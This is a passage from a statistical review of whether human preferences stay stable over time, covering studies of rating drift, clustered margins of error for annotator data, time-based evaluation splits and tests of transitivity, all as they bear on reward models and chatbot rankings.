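The evidence that the 153 people revised their priorities is weaker. The measure of how far their weights shifted sums the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall. It has a correlation of 0.74 with the session number, but estimation error would make the total grow even if a person's weights never changed. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that this group may simply have answered more randomly.

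### Ratings that shift within half an hour

Preferences may also change in response to what a system has just shown. Recommender systems often use bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly from a few options and learn from the ratings they receive. The classic versions assume each option's ratings come from a fixed distribution. To test this assumption, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, gave 78 people the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series. Forty people read the series in rotation, while the other 38 read all ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. Everyone rated each comic from 1 to 9 and finished in under 30 minutes.

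If preferences stayed fixed, the order of the comics would not affect their average ratings. But readers rated three of the five series significantly higher in rotation, by 0.29 to 0.57 points. Daily comic readers rated all five lower in rotation, by 0.39 to 0.69 points, while the others rated all five higher, by 0.55 to 1.47 points.

The published confidence intervals for the overall effect are too narrow because they were calculated as if one person's ten ratings of a series were unrelated. Total scores varied so much between people that the average difference over all five series, 0.30 points, has a standard error of about 0.25. The contrast between daily and occasional readers is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from groups of only 16 to 23 people.

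Even a reliable difference wouldn't prove that anyone's taste in comics had changed. Occasional readers may have liked variety all along, or grown bored with one series. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom read 50 comics in a row. Whether tastes changed hardly matters for a bandit algorithm, because the rating depends on what came before in either case.

### Judging the same item again after days or weeks

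People who label text to train language software seldom judge the same text twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 publications in computational linguistics and found only 56 relevant ones that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. In their experiment, 16 people labelled 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own labels 74% of the time, while two different people agreed 67% of the time. The researchers had chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so agreement on ordinary texts would probably be higher.

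In one of the experiment's four tasks, people judged whether an expression in a sentence referred to anything. About 20% of the labels changed. Hardly anyone has a preference about that question, so the changes almost certainly came from errors or ambiguous sentences. When people judged whether texts were offensive, where their values could matter, about 26% of the labels changed. The tasks may differ in difficulty, but the comparison shows how much inconsistency can arise without any change in values.

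Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify why answers vary by comparing how often people agree with themselves over time and with each other, but this did not work in practice. Under their scheme, if people contradict both themselves and each other, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. If they are consistent but disagree with each other, they probably have different perspectives. If they agree with each other at each point but change together, society's values may have shifted. Experts sorted the texts into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward ones, but these judgements did not explain the rates of agreement, and the experts often disagreed among themselves.

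Their review also describes two studies in which people contradicted themselves more as the interval between labels grew, one with gaps from minutes to days and the other with gaps from a week to a month. Drift would have this effect, but so would forgetting, since someone who remembers their first label can repeat it.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which ten people compared 75 pairs of chatbot answers to their own earlier questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a second verdict of "about the same" counted as a change. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance, although it fits the finding that close calls are less stable.

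Other judgements look more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale, and their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average when they saw the same pair again. But they were judging similarity rather than choosing what they wanted. An average change of 0.25 could also mean that a quarter of the ratings moved by a full point.

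People in these studies did not have to live with the consequences of the answers. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when a related email arrives. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. They changed their trust rating in 40 cases and lowered it in 32 of those.

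This result is exploratory because the study had only eight participants, and only trust, one of five qualities rated, showed a statistically significant overall change. The follow-up also asked people whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged revisions. Still, the interviews suggest reasons for changed ratings that would not show up if people were asked the same question repeatedly in a laboratory. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the employer had repealed the policy. This person wanted accurate information both times and lowered the rating only after learning that the answer was wrong.

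### Rising standards over fifteen months

Chatbot Arena, a public website, provides a much longer record. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time.

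They assume that a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below some standard $r$:

$$\text{both bad} \iff \max(q_a, q_b) < r,$$

where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the qualities of the two answers as the voter sees them. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 4. A voter with a standard of 5 picks the first answer, but a voter with a standard of 7 says that both are bad. The ranking of the answers is the same in both cases.

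For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, so new voters with higher standards don't fully explain the increase, though an address may cover several people. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

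Voters may also have started asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, length and estimated difficulty of the prompts, but the records don't contain the prompts, so some of the rise could still come from changes these controls miss.

The results are fairly reassuring for a reward model trained on comparisons, since the Bradley–Terry model uses only which answer people preferred. They are more worrying for data that label single answers as acceptable or unacceptable, because an answer that passed in 2023 might fail in 2024. However, as with the averages in Wilcox's experiment, the share could have stayed flat even if different people changed in opposite directions.

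### Attitudes to risk over months and years

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (Bagaïni et al., 2025) combined data from panels that measured the same people repeatedly. People's own reports of how willing they were to take risks were more stable over time than their behaviour in tasks such as choosing between gambles.

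Measurement error could produce this result even if behaviour changes no faster than self-image. If errors are independent, the correlation between two measurements equals the correlation between the true preferences times the measure's reliability. Suppose a gambling task has a reliability of 0.5, so that two scores from the same day correlate at 0.5. If true preferences a year apart correlate at 0.9, the scores will correlate at $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. An analyst who ignored the unreliability would think that preferences had changed a great deal.

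Correlations can also make preferences look more stable than they are. If everyone becomes more cautious by the same amount, the correlation between the two years is perfect, but a model fitted in the first year would overestimate how many risks people take in the second. The rise in standards on Chatbot Arena may be a shared shift of this kind.

### What short studies leave open

Dropout limits what the kidney study can show. Of the 1,410 people who began it, 404 (29%) were included in the analysis, and only 9% completed all five sessions. People who return and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who don't. If so, the study underestimates instability in the wider population. The relabelling experiment also had high dropout, with only 16 of the 30 annotators who began completing both rounds.

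The choices were hypothetical, and the people making them were not doctors or patients. A transplant doctor who has thought about such cases for years may have more settled views. But the doctor may revise those views after watching a patient do badly, which no participant in the study could do.

Five sessions over a little more than a week are also too few to distinguish between patterns of change. A person who switches rules once, one who drifts steadily and one whose mood varies daily could all produce similar scores. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods, but their data can't show whether the small rise in prediction error would continue for months or level off once people knew the task.

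### Which changes a model ought to follow

Even if an analyst established that someone's choices had changed, it would still be unclear whether a model should follow the change. The people who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. In that case, Keswani and colleagues suggest, one could argue that the model should ignore the change and reflect choices made when the person considered all the information. But these people may instead have learned what mattered to them by making many choices, which would make their later choices the better guide. Son and colleagues give recent answers more weight, which would be right only under the second explanation.

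Timing could help to distinguish fatigue from a considered view. Fatigue should mostly lift between sessions, so a tired person would use more features again at the start of the next one, while a considered view would persist. This test isn't conclusive, because a person may remember a convenient shortcut and keep using it even after resting.

Deciding which rating to use is easier when the rating changed because of new information. The participant who discovered that the policy no longer existed would presumably want an assistant to use the later rating. The assistant should learn from that rating to check whether policies are current, but a model trained only on the drop in the rating could instead learn that this user has come to dislike policy summaries.

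Choices can also vary because a person is indifferent between the options. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who regards two patients as equally deserving may choose differently each time without having made a mistake or changed their mind. The person's rule is stable, but a model trained on one session would learn a preference that doesn't exist. Whether the model can represent a tie matters because the outcome affects the patients.

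Records of choices alone are often not enough to distinguish these cases, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. They also suggest showing people where their answers conflict. A person could then say which answer they stand by, or that they consider the patients equal. That reply deserves more weight than either original answer if the person has thought about both. But people can be wrong about their own reasons. In the kidney study, the features participants said were important did not always match the ones that best predicted their choices.

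## Which conclusions fail when the assumptions are wrong

When choices are not i.i.d., some conclusions from the same data can fail while others hold. Suppose 50 annotators compare answers from two chatbots, and some consistently favour the first chatbot while others favour the second. The share of comparisons that the first chatbot wins is still a sensible estimate of its average appeal, but the usual margin of error is far too small. If people's tastes later change, the share itself becomes outdated. Using such shares to test whether any individual's preferences are transitive can also give the wrong answer, even with unlimited data.

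### How much information the answers carry

Let $G$ annotators make $m$ comparisons each, and score an answer 1 if the first chatbot wins and 0 if it loses. Each answer has variance $\sigma^2$, any two answers from the same annotator have correlation $\rho$, and different annotators are independent. The variance of one annotator's total is then

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2,$$

because each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different answers adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of that annotator's average, and dividing again by $G$ gives the variance of the overall average:

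$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Gm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The fraction is the variance under i.i.d. sampling. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect.

With 50 annotators, 100 comparisons each and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$, so the 5,000 labels carry about as much information as 459 independent ones. For a chatbot that wins half its comparisons, the standard error of the win rate rises from 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. A win rate of 52% is then less than one standard error above an even split, but assuming independence would make it look like almost three.

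A correlation of 0.1 isn't extreme. If each annotator's answers are i.i.d. given that annotator's own winning rate $\pi_i$, and $\bar\pi$ is the average of these rates, then

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi_i)}{\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}.$$

When the average rate is 50%, $\rho = 0.1$ means that the personal rates have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. In the earlier population split evenly between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.64, and 5,000 labels from 50 people are equivalent to only about 78 independent labels.

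Collecting more labels from the same annotators adds little information. If the 50 annotators in the first example made 200 comparisons each, the equivalent number of independent labels would rise only from 459 to 478, and further comparisons from them could never raise it above $G/\rho = 500$. Recruiting another 50 annotators to make 100 comparisons each would instead raise it to 917.

### Resampling people instead of answers

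An analyst doesn't need to know $\rho$ to correct the margin of error. Let $s_{ci}$ be answer $i$ from annotator $c$, $\bar s$ the overall average and $n$ the total number of answers. The clustered standard error is the square root of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{ci}-\bar s)\Big)^2.$$

Squaring each annotator's sum includes the products of different answers by the same person, which the i.i.d. formula leaves out. If those answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the two formulas give similar results.

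*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents an equivalent formula for tests with several questions about the same passage, treating each passage as a cluster. It compares this formula with a mixed-effects model, which gives each cluster its own random deviation from the average. The mixed-effects model assumes that these deviations all have the same variance, but the clustered formula still works if the questions about some passages are much more alike than those about others.

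In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) ran simulations in which only the cluster-robust 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. They also took 81,937 messages from 9,808 human-annotated conversations, hid some ratings and tried to recover the averages. For humour, the interval that assumed independence missed the true average, while the clustered one included it. This is a single example, but it shows the problem can arise with thousands of clusters averaging only about eight messages each.

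A cluster bootstrap does the same job for estimates that have no simple formula, such as Bradley–Terry utilities. It draws annotators at random with replacement, keeps all of each drawn annotator's answers, refits the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting estimates measures the uncertainty.

Whether votes show a clear preference can depend on how the analysis groups them. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models. In one set of 20 pairs, they preferred the story by OpenAI's GPT-5 to the one by its older model GPT-4o 60% of the time. Treating the 140 votes as independent would give a 95% interval of about 52% to 68%. The published interval, from a mixed-effects model that accounts for differences between students and between story pairs, is 43% to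 78%, which, unlike the first, includes an even split.

The researchers calculated 18 such preference rates, for three pairings of models and six kinds of judgement. Ten of the 18 bootstrap intervals excluded 50% when they resampled story pairs, but only five did when they resampled students, the same number as under the mixed-effects model. Resampling pairs estimates how much a result would vary if the same seven students read new stories, while resampling students estimates how much it would vary with new readers. The students differed a great deal, with one preferring the newer, reasoning-trained models' stories in 80% of pairs and another in 37%. A bootstrap over only seven people also tends to understate the uncertainty.

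Some benchmarks still resample individual votes, including *WorldJen* (2026), which ranks six video generators using 2,696 votes from seven annotators. One annotator called the better video "much better" in 5% of comparisons and another in 63%, so they clearly used the scale differently. The published intervals may be reasonable for these seven people but too narrow for viewers in general. *CoArena* (2026) uses a stricter method to rank AI agents by people's votes. In a worked example with 211 votes on five agents, every agent gets an interval if 211 different people voted, but none does if the votes came from three people.

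Votes from different people can also be dependent. A news story might affect everyone's votes in the same week, and resampling people would miss this. A block bootstrap resamples whole stretches of time instead. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French website where visitors compare chatbots, resamples single votes for its main intervals and whole weeks as a check. It warns that the weekly check does not replace clustering by user.

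An analyst can apply a block bootstrap to one person's long record too, by resampling runs of consecutive answers that are long enough for the influence of earlier answers to fade. This accounts for passing moods but not for lasting drift, because a person who changes their mind once in the whole record provides only one example of a change, and resampling cannot add new examples.

Ignoring dependence can also make a margin of error too wide. When two language models answer the same test questions, hard questions lower both scores, so much of the variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. An analyst who treated the two sets of scores as unrelated would overstate the uncertainty in that difference.

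### Rankings that survive

Wider intervals do not always change a ranking. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four language models by the research ideas they propose. The models wrote proposals for 200 sets of related papers, giving six pairs per set. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11–27%, but all 10,000 resamples produced the same ranking. A 27% wider interval corresponds to a design effect of about 1.6, which is mild compared with 10.9.

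A ranking can stay the same even when many labels change. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons between six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two groups' preferred answers differed in 29.8% of comparisons, but both groups ranked the models in the same order under four of five rules for combining labels.

Random label reversals can shrink the margin between two models without changing their order. If one model wins 70% of its comparisons with another and 30% of the labels then reverse at random, it still wins $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$. Reversals that mostly favoured one model could change the order. A reward model is also more vulnerable to reversed labels than a ranking of six models, because it learns from the individual labels and has to score answers to one prompt at a time.

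Another option is to model the annotators. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a data set of clinicians' judgements on mental healthcare, adds an offset and a slope for each clinician to the Bradley–Terry model, partly because some experts are stricter than others. All the clinicians still share one set of utilities in this model, so it can correct for different uses of the rating scale but not for real disagreement about which answer is best.

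### How strong a preference is

If a person's preferences change during a study, the pooled estimate may not describe their preferences at any point, and correcting its margin of error doesn't fix this. For example, someone might choose A over B with probability 0.9 in the first half of a study and 0.1 in the second. In the Bradley–Terry model, the utility gap is 2.2 in favour of A and then 2.2 in favour of B. The pooled choice proportion is 0.5, which gives a gap of zero. An analyst would conclude that this person is indifferent, although they had a strong preference in both halves. Collecting more answers on the same schedule would only make the analyst more confident in that conclusion.

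If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7 instead, the pooled figure of 0.8 still identifies the preferred option, but it gives a utility gap of 1.4 when the true gap fell from 2.2 to 0.8. The pooled figure is still the right one for some purposes, such as when a café wants to know how much coffee a customer bought last year, whether or not the customer's taste changed.

Predictions worsen most when the preferred option changes. Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability 0.9 in the first half of a record and 0.1 in the second. A model trained on the first half predicts A every time, so it is right for 10% of the second-half choices, whereas a coin toss would be right for 50%. Because the model still gives A a probability of 0.9, its average log loss, the loss used in reward-model training, is 2.08 per choice, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each option a probability of one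 half.

### Which answers to hold back

Analysts usually test a model on answers they held back from training, most often chosen at random. For the person who switched from A to B halfway through, a random training set contains answers from both halves, so the fitted probability of choosing A is about 0.5 and the model gets about half of the test answers right. An indifferent person would produce the same result, so the test doesn't reveal the change.

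A random split can overstate accuracy even more when the model is more flexible. Suppose the model also uses the date of each answer. With a random split, every test answer falls among training answers from the same period, so the model learns that this person usually chose A in spring and B in autumn, and it predicts 90% of the test answers correctly. In use, however, it must predict answers later than any in its training data. If the analyst had trained it in spring, it would have predicted only 10% of the autumn answers correctly.

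The table compares three ways of splitting the data. Splitting by time means training on the first half of the period and testing on the second. Splitting by person means training on some people and testing on others. In every case, a person picks their preferred option with probability 0.9.

| Expected accuracy | Random split | Split by time | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches from A to B halfway; the model ignores dates | 50% | 10% | 50% |
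| Everyone switches from A to B halfway; the model uses dates | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Half the people prefer A and half prefer B, and nobody changes; the model has a parameter for each person | 90% | 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the model predicts well for people in its training data but no better than chance for anyone else. That may be acceptable for an assistant that will keep serving the same person, but it is a serious flaw in a reward model that learns from 50 annotators and is then used to train a chatbot for millions of users.

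Schnabel, Wan and Yang (2022), in *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice*, surveyed 223 papers on recommender systems from 2016 to 2021. They found that researchers had tested almost all the methods only on users and items that also appeared in the training data, and they warn that such tests can overestimate performance. To test a model on new users, they recommend keeping every user in the test set out of the training set. To test whether it keeps up with new data, they propose a replay, in which the analyst divides each user's record into successive batches, trains the model on the first, and then tests and updates it on later batches in turn. A replay shows when predictions got worse and how quickly they recovered, which a single split by time can't show.

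A random split can also leak test answers when the pairs come from rankings. If a labeler ranked response A above B and B above C, the split might put A–B and B–C in the training set and A–C in the test set. The training data would already imply the test answer. Keeping all pairs from one ranking in the same set avoids this.

Real changes may be much milder than a complete switch. When Keswani and colleagues tested their models of kidney choices on later sessions, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points. This suggests that splitting the data by time will often lower measured accuracy slightly, but an analyst can't know this for a new data set without trying it.

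### Whether preferences are transitive

Choice proportions can be accurate and still mislead an analyst about how a person's preferences fit together. In 2011, Birnbaum invented two people who each compare A, B and C in pairs in 100 separate rounds:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with the ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with the ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with the ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
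| Rounds with A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Rounds with B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Chose A over B** | 66% | 66% |
| **Chose B over C** | 67% | 66% |
| **Chose A over C** | 33% | 34% |

The first person gives transitive answers in every round and the second in none, but their choice proportions are almost identical. Both sets of proportions satisfy the triangle inequality, $P(AB)+P(BC)-P(AC) \le 1$. The left side is 1.00 for the first person and 0.98 for the second, so the intransitive person satisfies it by a slightly larger margin.

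The same result holds for a range of proportions. If someone gives the first cycle in a share $s$ of rounds and the opposite cycle in the rest, the left side of the inequality is $s + s - (1-s) = 3s-1$, which is at most 1 when $s$ is at most two thirds. The inequality for the opposite cycle requires $s$ to be at least one third. Anyone who switches between the two cycles with $s$ in this range will pass every triangle inequality without ever giving a transitive set of answers.

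A mixture of transitive and intransitive patterns can pass as well. If someone shows the first cycle in half the rounds and the ranking A, C, B in the other half, the left side is $1+0.5-0.5=1$. (Birnbaum's table lists this mixture as 66 rounds to 34, which would fail, but the choice proportions printed below it match an even split.)

His longer example has 200 rounds. The person picks A over B in 79.5% of them, B over C in 60% and A over C in 40.5%, so the left side of the inequality is 0.99. (The article prints 59.5% for A over C, but the frequencies show that this is the figure for C over A.) An analyst who looked only at these proportions would find no reason to doubt transitivity. The response patterns are much more informative:

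| Choices from A–B, B–C and A–C | Observed rounds | Predicted by independent answers | Predicted by two true patterns with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 25 | 38.7 | 24.6 |
| A, B, C (a cycle) | 71 | 55.0 | 70.7 |
| A, C, A | 39 | 26.8 | 39.8 |
| A, C, C | 24 | 38.1 | 23.8 |
| B, B, A | 6 | 10.1 | 6.4 |
| B, B, C | 18 | 14.4 | 18.3 |
| B, C, A (the opposite cycle) | 11 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| B, C, C | 6 | 9.9 | 6.2 |

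The model that assumes independence fits badly, with a chi-square of 26.71 against a 1% critical value of 13.3. Adding transitivity leaves the chi-square at 26.71. Someone who never tested independence could therefore compare the two models and conclude that assuming transitivity does not worsen the fit.

The last column comes from a true-and-error model with only two true patterns. The person's true preferences follow the first cycle in 66% of rounds and the ranking A, C, B in 34%, with error rates of 18–21%. The model's chi-square is 0.10, while Birnbaum could not get a true-and-error model with only transitive patterns below 32.8.

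He invented the frequencies, so the excellent fit is not evidence of how people behave. The diagnosis also depends on errors being independent, because a person with transitive preferences who tends to make certain mistakes together could produce too many cycles as well.

Birnbaum and Wan repeated the exercise with choices simulated from five processes: two transitive, two intransitive in about two thirds of sessions, and one i.i.d. All five produced similar choice proportions, such as 62–66% for A over B. For one of the intransitive processes, the best transitive true-and-error model had a misfit of 7,705 over 10,000 sessions, while a model that allowed cycles had an acceptable misfit of 68. With 50 sessions, the difference would still be about 40, roughly four times the critical value.

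For the i.i.d. process, by contrast, the response patterns were consistent with both a mixture of rankings and a single fixed ranking with error rates of about 35%, so an analyst could not tell which had produced them. An analyst can therefore use dependence between choices to identify the mixture, even though that dependence invalidates the usual test.

### When a violation is too small to matter

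Birnbaum says that Cha and colleagues conceded that choice proportions misdiagnose some of his invented examples. Cha and colleagues argue that those examples look nothing like the Illinois data. In two of Birnbaum's invented data sets, a person gives one set of answers for several rounds and then switches to another. Cha and colleagues' reversal test rejected i.i.d. for all ten questions in both sets, but for only about 3% of the questions in the Illinois experiment. This is some evidence that the Illinois participants did not keep each pattern for a long time. But the test cannot detect someone who alternates between two cycles at random, because that person's answers to any single question are i.i.d.

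They also suggest that any violation in the Illinois data may be too slight to affect the conclusion. Their check for a warm-up effect supports this, because the linear order model fitted about as well without the first four showings of every pair.

The reanalysis is less comforting for two of the 18 students. The table shows their $G^2$, the measure of misfit to the linear order model:

| | All 20 showings | Last 16 showings |
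|---|---|---|
| Student 16, first cash set | 16.46 | 19.43 |
| Student 16, second cash set | 9.51 | 16.68 |
| Student 4, first cash set | 3.76 | 8.91 |

If the choice proportions had stayed the same, dropping a fifth of the answers would have cut each figure by a fifth. All three figures rose, so including the early answers may have obscured some intransitivity. Some of the rise could be chance, particularly for student 4, who stands out only because of the later result.

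However, Birnbaum had noticed student 4 because the student's usual choices among gambles A (the safest) to E formed a cycle: C over B 80% of the time, D over C 85%, E over D 90%, but B over E 80%. All four of these choices appeared together in 12 of the 20 rounds. If answers were independent and preferences transitive, the probability of that combination in any one round would be at most 0.316, and 12 or more such rounds would occur less than 1% of the time. Birnbaum points out that there are five ways to pick four gambles from five, so even this result might be due to chance.

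The main conclusion, that preferences are transitive, no longer depends on whether the Illinois students' answers were i.i.d., because other evidence supports it without that assumption. Birnbaum, who criticised the method, also thinks there is very little evidence for the kind of intransitivity that Tversky reported. He and Gutierrez analysed the response patterns of the 327 people who chose between similar gambles and estimated that only 1% were truly intransitive on a set of three choices. Among the 183 most consistent people, 141 showed the same transitive order and 17 its exact opposite.

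The more answers there are, the smaller a violation must be to be harmless. A correlation of 0.02 among one person's 20 answers to a question gives a design effect of 1.38, which makes the usual standard error about 15% too small. The same correlation among 1,000 labels from one annotator gives a design effect of 21.

Passing a test of i.i.d. doesn't prove that a violation is small. Birnbaum and Wan simulated 20 people, with 20 sessions each, whose preferences drifted. Birnbaum's variance test detected a violation in seven of the 20, and his correlation test in five. With records this short, an analyst learns more by repeating the main analysis under a different assumption, as Cha and colleagues did, than by only testing i.i.d.

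### Checks and remedies

The right check depends on what the analyst wants to infer:

| Inference | Harmful violation | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for an average or a ranking | Answers from the same person, prompt or week are correlated | Compare intervals from resampling single answers and whole clusters | Clustered standard errors or a cluster bootstrap; more people instead of more answers from each |
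| Current strength of a preference | The choice probability changes during or after recording | Estimate it separately from early and late answers | Newer data, or a model of the change |
| Accuracy on future choices | Drift | Split by time, or replay the record in order | Regular updates, tested on the next batch |
| Accuracy for new people | Heterogeneity | Split by person | A broader sample; a few answers from each new person |
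| Transitivity | Preferences change between rounds, so answers to different questions are dependent | Compare response patterns with the product of the choice proportions | Ask each question twice per block and model the patterns |
| What a person who is still learning wants | Behaviour changes while preferences stay fixed | Compare early and late behaviour | A model of learning, or training before recording |
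| Effect of one choice on the next | Lasting differences between people look like habit | Add person-specific parameters and see whether the effect shrinks | Randomly change some people's earlier choices |
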